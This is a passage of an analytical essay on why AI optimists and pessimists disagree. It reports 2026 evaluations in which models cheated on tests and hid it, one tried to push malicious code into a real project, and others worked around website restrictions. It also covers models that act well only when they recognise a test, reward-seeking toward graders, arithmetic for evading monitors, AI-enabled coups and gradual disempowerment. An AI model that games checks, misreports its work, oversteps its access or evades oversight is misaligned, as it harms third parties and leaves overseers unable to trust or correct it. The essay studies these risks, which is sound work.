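A pessimist would point out that a model that cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario, and never in the other 24, would also average 0.8%. The headline of Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) expresses a further worry, that small-scale cheating is a sign of worse to come when more is at stake. Even at a rate of 0.8%, a company that gave such a model a million tasks a day that resembled the tests would have to find about 8,000 cases of cheating each day.

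Any such rate also depends on how much cheating the testers catch. In July the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, published results for five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. AISI had not prompted any of them to cheat. It used another AI to search the records of the runs, and warns that its figures are lower bounds because that AI may miss cases. NIST, the American standards body, likewise describes its cheating figures as detections by its current tool rather than absolute claims about any model.

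The reported rate of cheating can therefore fall while the true rate rises. Suppose one model cheats in 10% of runs and the monitor catches 80% of those cases, while its successor cheats in 16% of runs but hides it better, so the monitor catches only 25%. The reported rate would fall from 8% to 4%. According to The Decoder, AISI has also warned that the harm could grow even if the rate of cheating stays constant, because more capable models may find methods that are harder to detect and do more damage.

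### An attack on a real software project

In its own tests the same month, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across seven models, with internet access on and misuse filters off (Lagonsin, 2026, *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*). In 10 of those runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 (Constellation Research, *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried*). The most serious was an attempt to get malicious code into a real open-source project. The developer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. AISI added that the test conditions don't reflect how Mythos 5 is used commercially.

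*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) tested the most innocent explanation for the model's behaviour, that it believed everything was a simulation. AISI replayed the scenario and told Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person, but the attack rate didn't fall. Yet when the researchers asked the model about such an attack separately, it often said that attacking would be harmful.

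This result supports Soares's distinction between knowing what people want and caring about it, and counts against Pope's prediction that networks would easily connect the two, at least in a test that rewarded breaking into things. But a model that has seen many invented scenarios may treat the statement that a target is a real person as part of the fiction.

AISI also found that newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested. The drop in attacks, which an optimist would call progress within a few months, may therefore come partly from models recognising the test. In an invented example, an old model attacks in 20% of runs and never suspects a test. A new one attacks in 5% of runs, suspects a test in 60%, and never attacks when it does. The new model attacks in 12.5% of the runs where it suspects nothing, so half of the apparent improvement comes from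 recognising the test. AISI's result does not show how much of the drop in Claude's attacks is real improvement.

### Unintended actions on real websites

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports related behaviour by Claude, which took unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude ran into a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Fortune and The Business Times reported in October that one model had sent a false tip to a police website in Philadelphia, and that the police objected that Anthropic took two months to detect and report it.

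Anthropic had already reviewed four incidents in which Claude was told during an evaluation that it was in a simulation without internet access, although a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. To look for more cases, Anthropic scanned its records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. It found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This is reassuring if the review was reliable, but a pessimist would point out that one Claude model was checking the work of others and might overlook the same things they do.

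Sam (2026), in *Tracing the rogue ideology of the frontier labs to their product choices*, a critical newsletter, notes a reading that suits neither side. Some people see the year's incidents as evidence of careless testing and poor network security rather than of AI escaping its makers' control. The misconfigured connection fits this reading well, and Narayanan and Kapoor would say that an agent should never have had access it didn't need. But both explanations can be true of the same event, since either tighter security or a better-behaved agent would have prevented it. People who accept the power premise care more about the agent's behaviour, because they expect future systems to get past most security measures.

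### Models that side with their grader

These incidents reveal little about why a model misbehaves. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested one possible cause in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. A model may have learned to aim for whatever is rewarded by its *grader*, the automated process that scores its work in training. As with Marks's thumbs-up button, this doesn't show in the model's behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

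Højmark and colleagues separated them by changing what the model believes. They wrote thousands of fake memos, articles and manuals that described a grader with one preference and company leaders with the opposite one, and trained a copy of the model on them. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If the model follows the grader, the two copies will behave differently, each leaning towards what it was taught the grader prefers. The team trained the beliefs in rather than stating them in a prompt, partly because a capable model might disbelieve the prompt or recognise it as a test. AISI's replay is open to the same doubt because it only told the model that its target was real.

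Højmark and colleagues applied the method to snapshots of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it can finish the job only by breaking the promise. It broke the promise at these rates:

| Snapshot | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
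|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern. The team also tested trivial style preferences, such as whether the grader likes single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding tests, the late snapshots followed the grader more than the early ones did, while their behaviour in conflicts between users, company leaders and the law changed comparatively little.

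The evidence has limits. On two of the four main coding tests, the growth was smaller and the results were mixed. The snapshots also lacked the safety training that the publicly released o3 had. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on the open model Olmo 3 and found no such effect. Reinforcement learning evidently can make a model follow its grader, but it doesn't always do so.

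An optimist might point to the right-hand column, where the late snapshot broke its promise less often than the early one did when each believed that the grader rewarded honesty. On this reading, training made the model easier for developers to steer, because they set the rewards. They need to reward honesty and make sure the model knows it.

Højmark and colleagues conclude, more pessimistically, that if a model is honest because a grader rewards honesty, nothing makes it act as its developers intended when no grader is present. If the grader makes mistakes, the model will aim for work that looks right to the grader. It may also do very well on alignment tests, because a test is another kind of grader. Developers could train away the bad behaviour they find, but the model might learn only what people reward in those situations.

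### Why such habits spread

Other researchers have begun to describe *trait hitchhiking*, in which training spreads a trait that developers never meant to reward but that happens to accompany good results. For example, if confident-sounding answers are correct more often, rewarding correct answers will also make a model sound more confident. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation, which biologists use to relate the spread of a trait to its correlation with reproductive success. In a simulation with fixed rewards, traits that correlated positively with reward became more common, and traits that correlated negatively became rarer. Traits that never appeared could not spread, even if they would have been useful.

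The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an approximate formula for the speed:

dL/dt ≈ c × g × π × (1 − π)

Here π is the share of the model's attempts that show the behaviour, and L is the logarithm of its odds, π/(1 − π). The reward advantage of the behaviour over the alternatives is g, and c is a constant that depends on the training method. The change is slow when the behaviour is rare, because training seldom gets a chance to reinforce it. If g stays constant, an unwanted behaviour takes more than three times as long to grow from 1% to 10% as it then takes to go from 10% to 90%. A developer who saw it rise slowly to 5% and expected the same pace to continue would underestimate how quickly it would become common.

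But a developer who knew the formula could predict it. The Beam team used how common various behaviours were before reinforcement learning, and how much reward each would earn, to predict their growth more accurately than it could from their initial frequency alone. Good habits can spread too. OpenAI has reported that rewarding traits such as truthfulness and acceptance of correction in realistic scenarios improved a model's results on several other alignment tests. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reproduced this on one open model but found much weaker effects on others.

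Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduce a more general framework in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward. Suppose a model makes 10,000 training attempts. If all of them are in one environment, a habit that suits that environment can be reinforced 10,000 times. If they are spread evenly over 100 environments, each local habit can be reinforced only 100 times, but the strategy of working out what the grader rewards can still be reinforced 10,000 times. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the same hypothesis. In that model, reward-seeking came to dominate even when it was very rare at first, provided the training was varied enough.

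This is awkward for optimists, because varied training is also the obvious way to make an AI generally useful and to fix a fault that appears only in unfamiliar situations. They can reply that once a framework identifies the pressure, developers know what to change. For now the framework's claim is a prediction, and Olmo's result shows that real models don't always behave as predicted.

Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, gives the most pessimistic account, with the attack on Hugging Face as the example. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for completing its mission and pays a penalty of 2 if a monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. It succeeds 30% of the time within the rules and 80% of the time if it breaks them. With d as the chance of getting caught, breaking the rules pays when

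0.8 − 2d > 0.3

which means whenever d is below 25%. If the monitor catches half of all violations, training teaches the agent to obey. If the agent gets better at avoiding detection until the monitor catches only one violation in ten, the same rewards teach it to disobey. Baum argues that more training can therefore make an agent less safe, and that it leads the agent to treat safety rules as obstacles rather than as evidence of what people want.

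If a developer raised the penalty from 2 to 10, the agent would do better by obeying as long as the monitor caught more than 5% of violations. But no penalty helps with violations that the monitor never catches. Baum also expects that an agent that can tell alignment training from ordinary work could learn to follow the rules only during the training. That would explain why Mythos 5 could say that an attack was harmful and carry one out anyway, though AISI's experiment doesn't show that this is what happened.

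### Why neither side has moved

Optimists see researchers finding and reducing faults. The best agents rarely cheat, newer Claude models attack less, and Chen and colleagues had AI agents reduce ten faults in small models. Pessimists see models that recognise when they are being tested, and fixes that work only while people can check the result. MIRI cites Schoen and colleagues, who found models acting innocently to pass tests they would otherwise fail. When OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had to choose between the grader's wishes and the user's, Højmark and colleagues saw it treat the choice as a test and side with the user.

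If a model can tell when it is being tested, its good behaviour in tests is weak evidence that it is reliable. Suppose a model is either reliably good or good only when it thinks someone is checking. A reliable model passes a certain test 95% of the time. A model of the other kind passes 30% of the time if it can't recognise the test, and 90% of the time if it usually can. Someone who begins with even odds and sees a pass should become 76% confident that the model is reliable if the test can't be recognised, but only 51% confident if it usually can. In that second case, an optimist who starts at 90% and reasons correctly would end up at 90.5%, and a pessimist who starts at 10% and does the same would end up at 10.5%, so they would still disagree almost as much as before.

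A failure is more informative. In the second case, it lowers the chance that the model is reliable from 50% to 33%. The incidents of 2026 worried optimists less than this might suggest, because optimists are mostly judging whether developers can find and fix faults, rather than whether any one model is free of them. A fault that developers catch and repair can leave optimists just as confident in that ability, or even more so.

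Optimists and pessimists can both cite an experiment on automated auditors. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small Claude model to investigate other models for hidden faults. When they rewarded it for alarming findings, it learned to manufacture them. They then had a judge compare pairs of investigations, and mixed in harmless models with nothing to find. The small auditor now scored 72.7 on audit quality, ahead of the much larger Claude Opus 4.6 at 68.0, and it rarely raised a false alarm. The first attempt went wrong and the researchers soon fixed it, as an optimist would expect. But a pessimist can point out that, for the training that worked, the researchers knew the right answers because they had planted the hidden faults themselves, and nobody will have such answers for a superintelligence.

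Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity. Højmark and colleagues report that a monitor reading the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 detected signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where it had written nothing about grading. This should worry anyone who relies on reading a model's reasoning, but it also means that researchers can sometimes detect what a model is responding to when it doesn't write about it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, is less hopeful, and warns in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (2026) that the tools for detecting misaligned AI are getting worse.

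### From systems people can check to superintelligence

In *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), Carlsmith calls a situation in which an AI could really succeed in going rogue a "dangerous input". All the tests above use safe inputs, or inputs dangerous only to a few people. Anyone who concludes from them that a superintelligence will be safe has to assume that good behaviour on safe inputs carries over to dangerous ones, while a prediction that it will be lethal depends on developers still using today's flawed methods when the dangerous inputs arrive. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) acknowledges a similar limit, saying that evaluations of today's models "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do" and that Apollo now gives priority to how training shapes behaviour.

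Conclusions about causes apply to future models better than measured rates do. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% cheating rate describes one model on 25 scenarios and may be out of date within months. The finding that rewarding results can teach a model to follow its grader will matter for as long as developers use that training method. It doesn't predict catastrophe, since a later stage of training might undo the effect. But anyone who claims that the method is safe for superintelligence now has to explain what will prevent that effect.

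Good results carry over if good behaviour survives the loss of supervision. Researchers could test this by training a model on work that people can check, then giving it work that it believes nobody can check but that they secretly can. If it behaves well, they could widen the gap between the two kinds of work and try again. The experiment would require changing a model's beliefs about its grader, which Højmark and colleagues have shown is possible. Each success would be a reason to expect success across a slightly wider gap. The last gap, to a system that really could take over, would remain, and Barak and Yudkowsky would still disagree about how much researchers had learned from the earlier ones.

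### What would change people's minds

Few people in this dispute have said in advance what result would change their minds. Amodei did not name one when he promised to stop, nor did Andreessen when he challenged the pessimists. MIRI's memo on developers' limited control lists many failures, but no success that would count against its view.

Hubinger comes closest to an exception. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he has already lowered one of his estimates in response to evidence. He would have reason to lower another if developers do a great deal of reinforcement learning on long tasks, the training that worries him most, and the resulting models don't seek power even when they don't know anyone is watching.

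Apollo Research asks whether future models will have misaligned preferences by default, and whether training against those preferences will fail. These questions could divide optimists and pessimists more sharply. Optimists can accept that models will have misaligned preferences by default, because developers might still correct them. If that training also fails, it would undermine any optimism that depends on alignment. Pessimists lose much of their case for expecting misalignment if models don't have such preferences by default, or if training reliably removes them rather than hiding them.

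The visible incidents of 2026 don't show whether Barak or Yudkowsky is right, because both expected failures before any catastrophe. If investigators found a capable model that had hidden a hostile aim for months without a slip, Barak would find that harder to explain. Yudkowsky would have more trouble explaining a theory that correctly predicted, several model generations in advance, how models' aims would change as they became more capable.

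## Dangers that remain if AI stays under control

Most of the pessimists described so far would be much less worried if someone found a reliable way to make a superintelligence obey its operators, but the scientist Michael Nielsen would not. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that the danger lies in the power that artificial superintelligence (ASI) gives to whoever uses it, and that it is a mistake to treat control as the fundamental question. He took part in OpenAI's founding meeting in 2015 but declined any further involvement, and he recalls in *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) that he couldn't shake the feeling that the long-run effects of AI might be terrible.

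His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A deep understanding of nature gives people the power to do harm as well as good.
2. ASI would speed up that understanding enormously and put it within reach of people with little expertise.
3. Developers can build safeguards into their own systems, but they can't make everyone else do the same.
4. Nature may contain a cheap and easy way to kill most of humanity, which ASI would help someone find.
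5. A world with ASI may therefore be heading for catastrophe even if every system obeys.

Nielsen's main example for the claim about knowledge is quantum mechanics, which led to semiconductors and much of modern medicine, but also to nuclear weapons. He doesn't see how anyone could have had the benefits without the danger. He grants that the claim is a rule of thumb. He thinks whether deeper understanding does more good than harm depends on our particular universe, so we can't settle it by logic.

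Some evidence supports the claim about safeguards. A group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt retrained an openly available model for only a few hundred dollars, and it then gave far more help with dangerous biology. Nielsen doubts that armed forces will accept a model that hides truths from them, and he expects many open-source developers to refuse as well. He also sees a lasting imbalance between understanding reality, which is a clear goal, and building safeguards, which depend on a shifting social consensus about what is too dangerous to reveal.

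In all these cases somebody controls the AI. A terrorist who strips out a model's safeguards gains control over it, and only the developer loses any. But Esvelt's group could retrain the model because its developer had published the weights. If a few companies kept the weights of the strongest models secret, outsiders couldn't retrain them. Nielsen doesn't expect secrecy to help for long, because he thinks that once someone has built a very expensive ASI, other people will probably learn to build cheap ones.

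### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The idea that nature may contain such a trap comes from Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial inventions, and some have been grey. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people cannot put a ball back. Nuclear weapons turned out grey because the material they need is very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one from household materials, and concludes that humanity was lucky.

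Nick Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless they sufficiently leave the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is roughly today's condition, in which states can't reliably stop small groups from doing forbidden things, and no reliable mechanism makes countries cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. For example, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had recruited more than 10,000 people by the mid-1990s, and its leaders ran secret weapons programmes meant to bring about the apocalypse.

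The danger from a means of mass destruction depends heavily on how many people have access to it. Suppose one person in a million would use it if they had it. If 1,000 people have it, the chance that at least one uses it is about 0.1%. If ten million people have it, about ten would use it, and the chance that at least one does is more than 99.995%.

Bostrom also describes vulnerabilities that involve no fanatics. A new weapon might give such an advantage to whichever country strikes first that frightened governments rush to use it. Millions of people might each do a little damage for ordinary reasons, as they do when they burn fossil fuels. Researchers might also miscalculate, as American physicists did in 1954 when they expected a test bomb to yield 6 megatons and it yielded 15. They had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would stay inert. An AI that does exactly what people ask could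 still help cause any of these disasters.

Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it's false. His threshold for devastation is also fairly low, covering anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population. Humanity could recover from a loss of that size. Nielsen's "recipe for ruin" has to be cheap, easy and capable of ending humanity or killing more than 90% of people, so someone could accept Bostrom's hypothesis and still doubt that such a recipe exists. One reader of *ASI existential risk* on the forum LessWrong thought hardly any physical technology outside biology could be one.

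Nielsen argues that great destruction need not take great effort, and gives the example of fire, which one person can start for free. He thinks cheap recipes for ruin very likely exist, but an acquaintance he greatly respects thinks this extremely unlikely. Neither can prove their view, and Nielsen attributes the disagreement to their different backgrounds. In *Which Future?* he prefers to ask how vulnerable the world is, since the answer changes over time. In 1900 no government could have threatened humanity's existence. By 1960 the great powers plausibly could, at enormous expense, and he thinks advances in bioengineering now put world-changing destruction within reach of much smaller groups.

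### The "AI control fallacy"

In a postscript added in June 2025, Nielsen coined the term *AI control fallacy* for confusing control over ASI with safety from it. He compares alignment researchers to a swimmer who wants to reach the Olympics, notices that her arms are weak, and devotes herself to strengthening them. Stronger arms help up to a point, but strength alone won't get her there. He also says that nobody protects a city from fire by making matches safe. Americans spent about $273 billion on fire protection in 2014, much of it on the buildings themselves, and still lost $55 billion to fire.

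An alignment researcher could agree with all of this and ask for more work on problems other than alignment. Nielsen goes further and argues that alignment research has probably made catastrophe more likely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback made ChatGPT polite enough to become a hugely successful product, and that success helped start the race to build ASI. He calls such work "market-supplied safety" because companies will pay for it whether or not anyone worries about extinction. This work brings ASI closer without making the world better able to cope with it.

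The four-part formula shows how this could happen. Suppose AI has gained overwhelming power, people have a 50% chance of losing control, and the chance of catastrophe is 90% if they lose control and 10% if they keep it. The total chance of catastrophe is then 50%. If alignment research cuts the chance of losing control to 10% and changes nothing else, the total falls to 18%. But if it also makes ASI arrive so early that nobody has prepared defences, the chance of catastrophe under human control (*b*) might rise from 10% to 50%, which would raise the total to 54%. On these invented numbers, alignment research does net harm only if *b* rises above about 46%, which is a very large effect for an earlier arrival to have.

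Nielsen would also have to show that companies would wait if alignment were worse. Google and xAI sell models that cheated in more than half of Gray Swan's test runs, so a badly behaved model can evidently reach the market. Nielsen admits the effects are complicated and says he very much hopes he is wrong.

Another objection from the LessWrong discussion is that what people should do still depends on whether they can control ASI. If they can, their best plan is to coordinate its development between companies and countries, but if they can't, they may need to stop building it. Nielsen's claim that control isn't fundamental to averting the risk is therefore too strong, even if he is right that the risk exists either way.

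Someone else there suggested aligning AI to the principle that it shouldn't develop technologies human institutions can't keep up with. People have sometimes foreseen such dangers early. Physicists thought of a nuclear chain reaction before anyone had discovered fission, and biologists recently abandoned one line of research because of what it might lead to. An ASI should be even better at foreseeing such dangers. This would work for every AI aligned to the principle, but Nielsen expects other people to build AI without it.

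Nielsen's expectation would be wrong if one aligned superintelligence could stop anyone from building a dangerous rival. Steven Byrnes raised this possibility and said that alignment *is* the goal in such a world. Nielsen answered that alignment is still a subsidiary goal, which the market will probably supply anyway. That may be a good reason for a young researcher to choose other work, but Nielsen thereby concedes Byrnes's point about the outcome. If a single system ends up in charge, nearly everything depends on its goals and on who can correct it.

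### Loyal machines and their owners

Nielsen fears that too many people will hold destructive power. Quintin Pope thinks AI will be easy to control, and warned in 2023 that this could concentrate power of all kinds among too few people. An AI has no legal right to resist its owner, and the best models cost so much to train that large organisations will lead their development. Today even the richest person can get extra intelligence only by hiring people, who have their own interests and can quit. Pope expects governments, companies and wealthy individuals to use AI to turn money directly into extremely loyal intelligence.

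A government could use AI that stays under control to read nearly all its citizens' messages and pick out the dissidents. Pope thinks societies probably don't recover once power becomes too centralised. The 1% risk that he and Belrose estimated was for extinction, so it doesn't cover a permanent dictatorship. But he also sees a force against centralisation, because running a model costs far less than training it, and a skill that is expensive to develop may soon be cheap for everyone.

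Dictators have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials. Suppose a coup needs 100 officers, and each independently has a 5% chance of refusing or raising the alarm. The chance that none of them does either is about 0.6%. If the plotters replace the officers with 100 copies of one obedient model, none would refuse. Perfect obedience removes the safeguard that people might refuse, though designers could restore some of it by building AI that refuses illegal orders. This is one reason to want a corrigible system, which accepts correction, rather than a submissive one, which obeys every order.

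A coup would also test how well its leader controlled the AI. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a report about how a small group might use AI to seize power, argued that the leader would have to trust the AI to take over the country and couldn't easily use people to supervise it. A misaligned AI could then keep the power for itself, so the leader most confident in their control may give the AI its best opportunity to escape it. If the AI did hand over power, the commenter added, alignment would seem to be working.

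### Losing influence without a rebellion

People might also lose power without anyone trying to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and states serve people fairly well today partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work. Employers pay workers because they need them, and the economy produces what those workers want to buy. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so even autocrats have a reason to keep the population educated and reasonably content.

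If AI does most of the work, governments depend less on their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which can more easily ignore what their people want. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might likewise have little reason to care. AI would also make it better at predicting and preventing protests.

This outcome can happen without anyone choosing it. Suppose half of an economy's firms insist that people make the important decisions, and grow by 2% a year, while the other half leave those decisions to AI and grow by 10%. After 30 years the cautious firms make up only about 9% of the economy, although none of them has changed its policy. The faster-growing firms can spend their profits on lobbying and advertising, which makes it harder for voters to reverse the shift. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) adds that people will probably lose ground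 to teams of humans and AI assistants before they have to compete with AI working alone.

Every AI in this scenario may do exactly what its owner wants. Each would count as controllable under standards bodies' definitions, but humanity as a whole would have lost the ability to change course. Kulveit and colleagues therefore conclude that aligning individual systems isn't sufficient, and they say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing this broader loss of control.

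In *relative disempowerment*, people stay rich but influence an ever smaller share of what happens, while most of the economy serves purposes that have nothing to do with them. In *absolute disempowerment*, AI companies and machines outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford basic necessities. Absolute disempowerment is plainly a catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that whether relative disempowerment is one too depends on what people value. It defines people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back. Ordinary delegation doesn't meet this test, because a patient who follows a doctor's advice, for example, can still change doctors.

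*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) offers some comfort by arguing that people might keep control of what they care about without directly controlling AI systems. For example, most citizens can't tell a central bank what to do, but they may still have stable money. That arrangement is safe only if someone can reform the bank when it fails.

The sociological objection is that people resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes such scenarios for including only feedback that makes matters worse. Workers who lose their jobs may strike, form parties or elect governments that restrict AI, long before they become powerless. *How to Count AIs* (2026) similarly expects political remedies, because people will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI.

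Kulveit and colleagues would answer that votes count for less when a government no longer needs the voters. Both sides can find support in the oil states. Norway has remained a democracy through decades of large oil earnings, but it was already one when it found the oil. Strong institutions may therefore survive if people build them before the money arrives. Jedlička's objection is also only partly reassuring, because he expects the resistance to involve serious social conflict, which the mere expectation of superintelligence might set off.

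### A method of control that some people don't use

In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Byrnes assumes for the sake of argument that there is an easy technical solution to controlling AI. He still thinks out-of-control AI is likely to take over, because some people won't use the solution.

Their reasons could be ordinary. Someone who badly wants better solar cells, or victory in a war, may decide that the best way to get them is to build an AI that pursues that goal just as intensely. Other people may find it unethical to create minds that exist only to serve. Some will trust a safeguard that doesn't work, some will welcome AI as the next step in evolution, and some will just want to see what happens.

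If 20 groups can build a superintelligence and each has a 95% chance of using the safe method, the chance that all 20 use it is only 36%. But one uncontrolled system would face 19 controlled ones and their owners, so a single lapse need not be fatal. Byrnes thinks the outcome depends on regulation and on whether attack is easier than defence. He leans towards pessimism and says reasonable people can disagree, but he considers it unreasonable to put the chance of a takeover as low as 1%.

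Some developers may not bother to control their AI, even if they could. Strictly speaking, this is a danger of losing control, but it belongs here because no further discovery about alignment would remove it. People who agree completely about how hard it is to control an AI can still disagree about how many developers will make the effort.

### Defence, distribution and institutions

The best-known optimistic answer to these dangers is Buterin's defensive acceleration, or d/acc, which he introduced in 2023. He wants to speed up protective technologies, especially those that let individuals and communities protect themselves without relying on a central authority. Nielsen supports this kind of work and would rather see talented people do it than work on alignment at a large company.

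Some of the defences may be affordable. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen passes on an observation that laboratory space built to contain dangerous germs costs only a few times as much as ordinary property in San Francisco. If biological disasters became common, rich countries could probably afford to make their buildings much safer. But defenders may have to rebuild a city, which could take far longer than an attacker needs to find one weakness. Some of Nielsen's readers therefore think that such defences would work only for a while, and that only an aligned superintelligence could provide lasting safety.

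Distributing AI widely protects people against a dictator, because no single group can then overpower the rest, but it may also help terrorists. If Nielsen is right about cheap recipes for ruin, giving everyone a powerful and obedient AI is among the most dangerous things anyone could do, though it may be a good protection against tyranny if he is wrong. Altman's plan to align superintelligence and then make it widely available depends on whether Nielsen is right as much as it depends on alignment.

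Bostrom's remedies carry the opposite risk. He thinks a general ability to survive black balls would require far more effective policing and global governance, up to real-time worldwide surveillance. Pope fears that a government will use these same tools to make itself permanent. Nielsen looks to cryptography for ways to get the safety without the tyranny. For instance, a company could screen orders for synthetic DNA while they stay encrypted, catching dangerous ones without learning what everyone else is working on. He says nobody yet knows how to build a whole surveillance system this way.

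Optimists can also point out that institutions have adapted to thousands of inventions, which Nielsen calls the best sceptical response to his argument. For example, deaths per airline passenger have fallen about 50-fold in 50 years, because crashes are obvious and airlines pay for them. Nielsen replies that institutions do much worse when the harm is slow or falls on other people, as with asbestos and carbon dioxide, and that ASI may produce new dangers faster than governments can respond. He admits in his postscript that a sceptic could have made a similar prediction about the last few thousand years. People in 5000 BCE would have expected ruin if told that each of their descendants would have a thousand times as much destructive power. Those descendants developed the rule of law and the separation of powers, although they had seven thousand years to do it.

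### Whether these dangers divide the two camps

Control is clearly not enough for a good future, but most of the remedies also need controllable AI, because a defender can't protect anyone with systems that might turn on him.

These dangers may not explain why optimists and pessimists disagree. Nielsen's own account partly supports the view that they disagree about whether AI can be controlled. He complains that many people dismiss existential risk altogether because they can't believe technology will ever escape human control. He considers this bad reasoning, but if he has described them correctly, they are optimists because they are confident in human control.

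If researchers discovered a cheap and reliable method of alignment tomorrow, Lifland's case for a pause would weaken, but the main concerns of Nielsen, Kulveit and colleagues, and Pope would remain. Nielsen would expect ASI to arrive sooner and might worry more. Kulveit and colleagues would still want a plan for keeping people influential. Pope already believes something close to such a method exists, and he still fears centralised power.

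Prominent optimists such as Amodei and Altman also worry about obedient AI in the wrong hands, so people who share this worry don't form a separate camp of pessimists. Unlike Nielsen, these optimists expect governments and defenders to keep up.

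## What surveys and forecasting studies find about the disagreement

Surveys of larger groups, and studies in which optimists and pessimists argued for weeks, only partly support the explanation that the two sides disagree about whether AI can be controlled. These studies are useful because essays by a few prominent people can't show why everyone else disagrees.

### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

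*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts. Field had invited 1,090, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Some statements concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Field defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

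The answers formed two clusters. People who thought future AIs will be tools without goals of their own also tended to think we can always turn off an AI that misbehaves, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. The other cluster consisted of people who expect advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and who think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Field calls these views "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". They also correspond to what people want to happen. Respondents who wanted AGI soon rated the statement about turning AIs off 3.4 on average, compared with 1.8 among those who never want AGI built.

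This looks like direct support for the control explanation, but the answers by profession are less clear:

| Statement | Share who agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
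| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |

Safety researchers and academics differ by 1.6 points on whether people can turn AIs off, but by only about half a point on whether AIs will have their own goals. They also differ by more than a point on both how soon powerful AI will arrive and whether today's methods lead to it.

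Field found that the belief that AGI is too far away correlated strongly with the other beliefs. Some people in the "tool" cluster may therefore be calm because powerful AI seems distant to them, not because they have thought about how to control it. They may also have been thinking of today's systems when they agreed that we can always turn off "our AIs", since the statement doesn't mention how capable the AIs are.

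The column for safety researchers is also based on very few people, at most ten (9.3% of the sample). Most of them came from the Cambridge fellowship that paid for the survey. Their averages for all nine statements are exact multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered.

Field suggests that many sceptics are unfamiliar with the arguments. 63% of respondents had never heard of Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis or knew only its name. Among those who knew the idea of scalable oversight well, 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks are overstated was only −0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. People who are already worried may also be more likely to read about alignment. Field had each respondent read one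 of four short passages, chosen at random, and none clearly changed respondents' views.

### Eight weeks of argument

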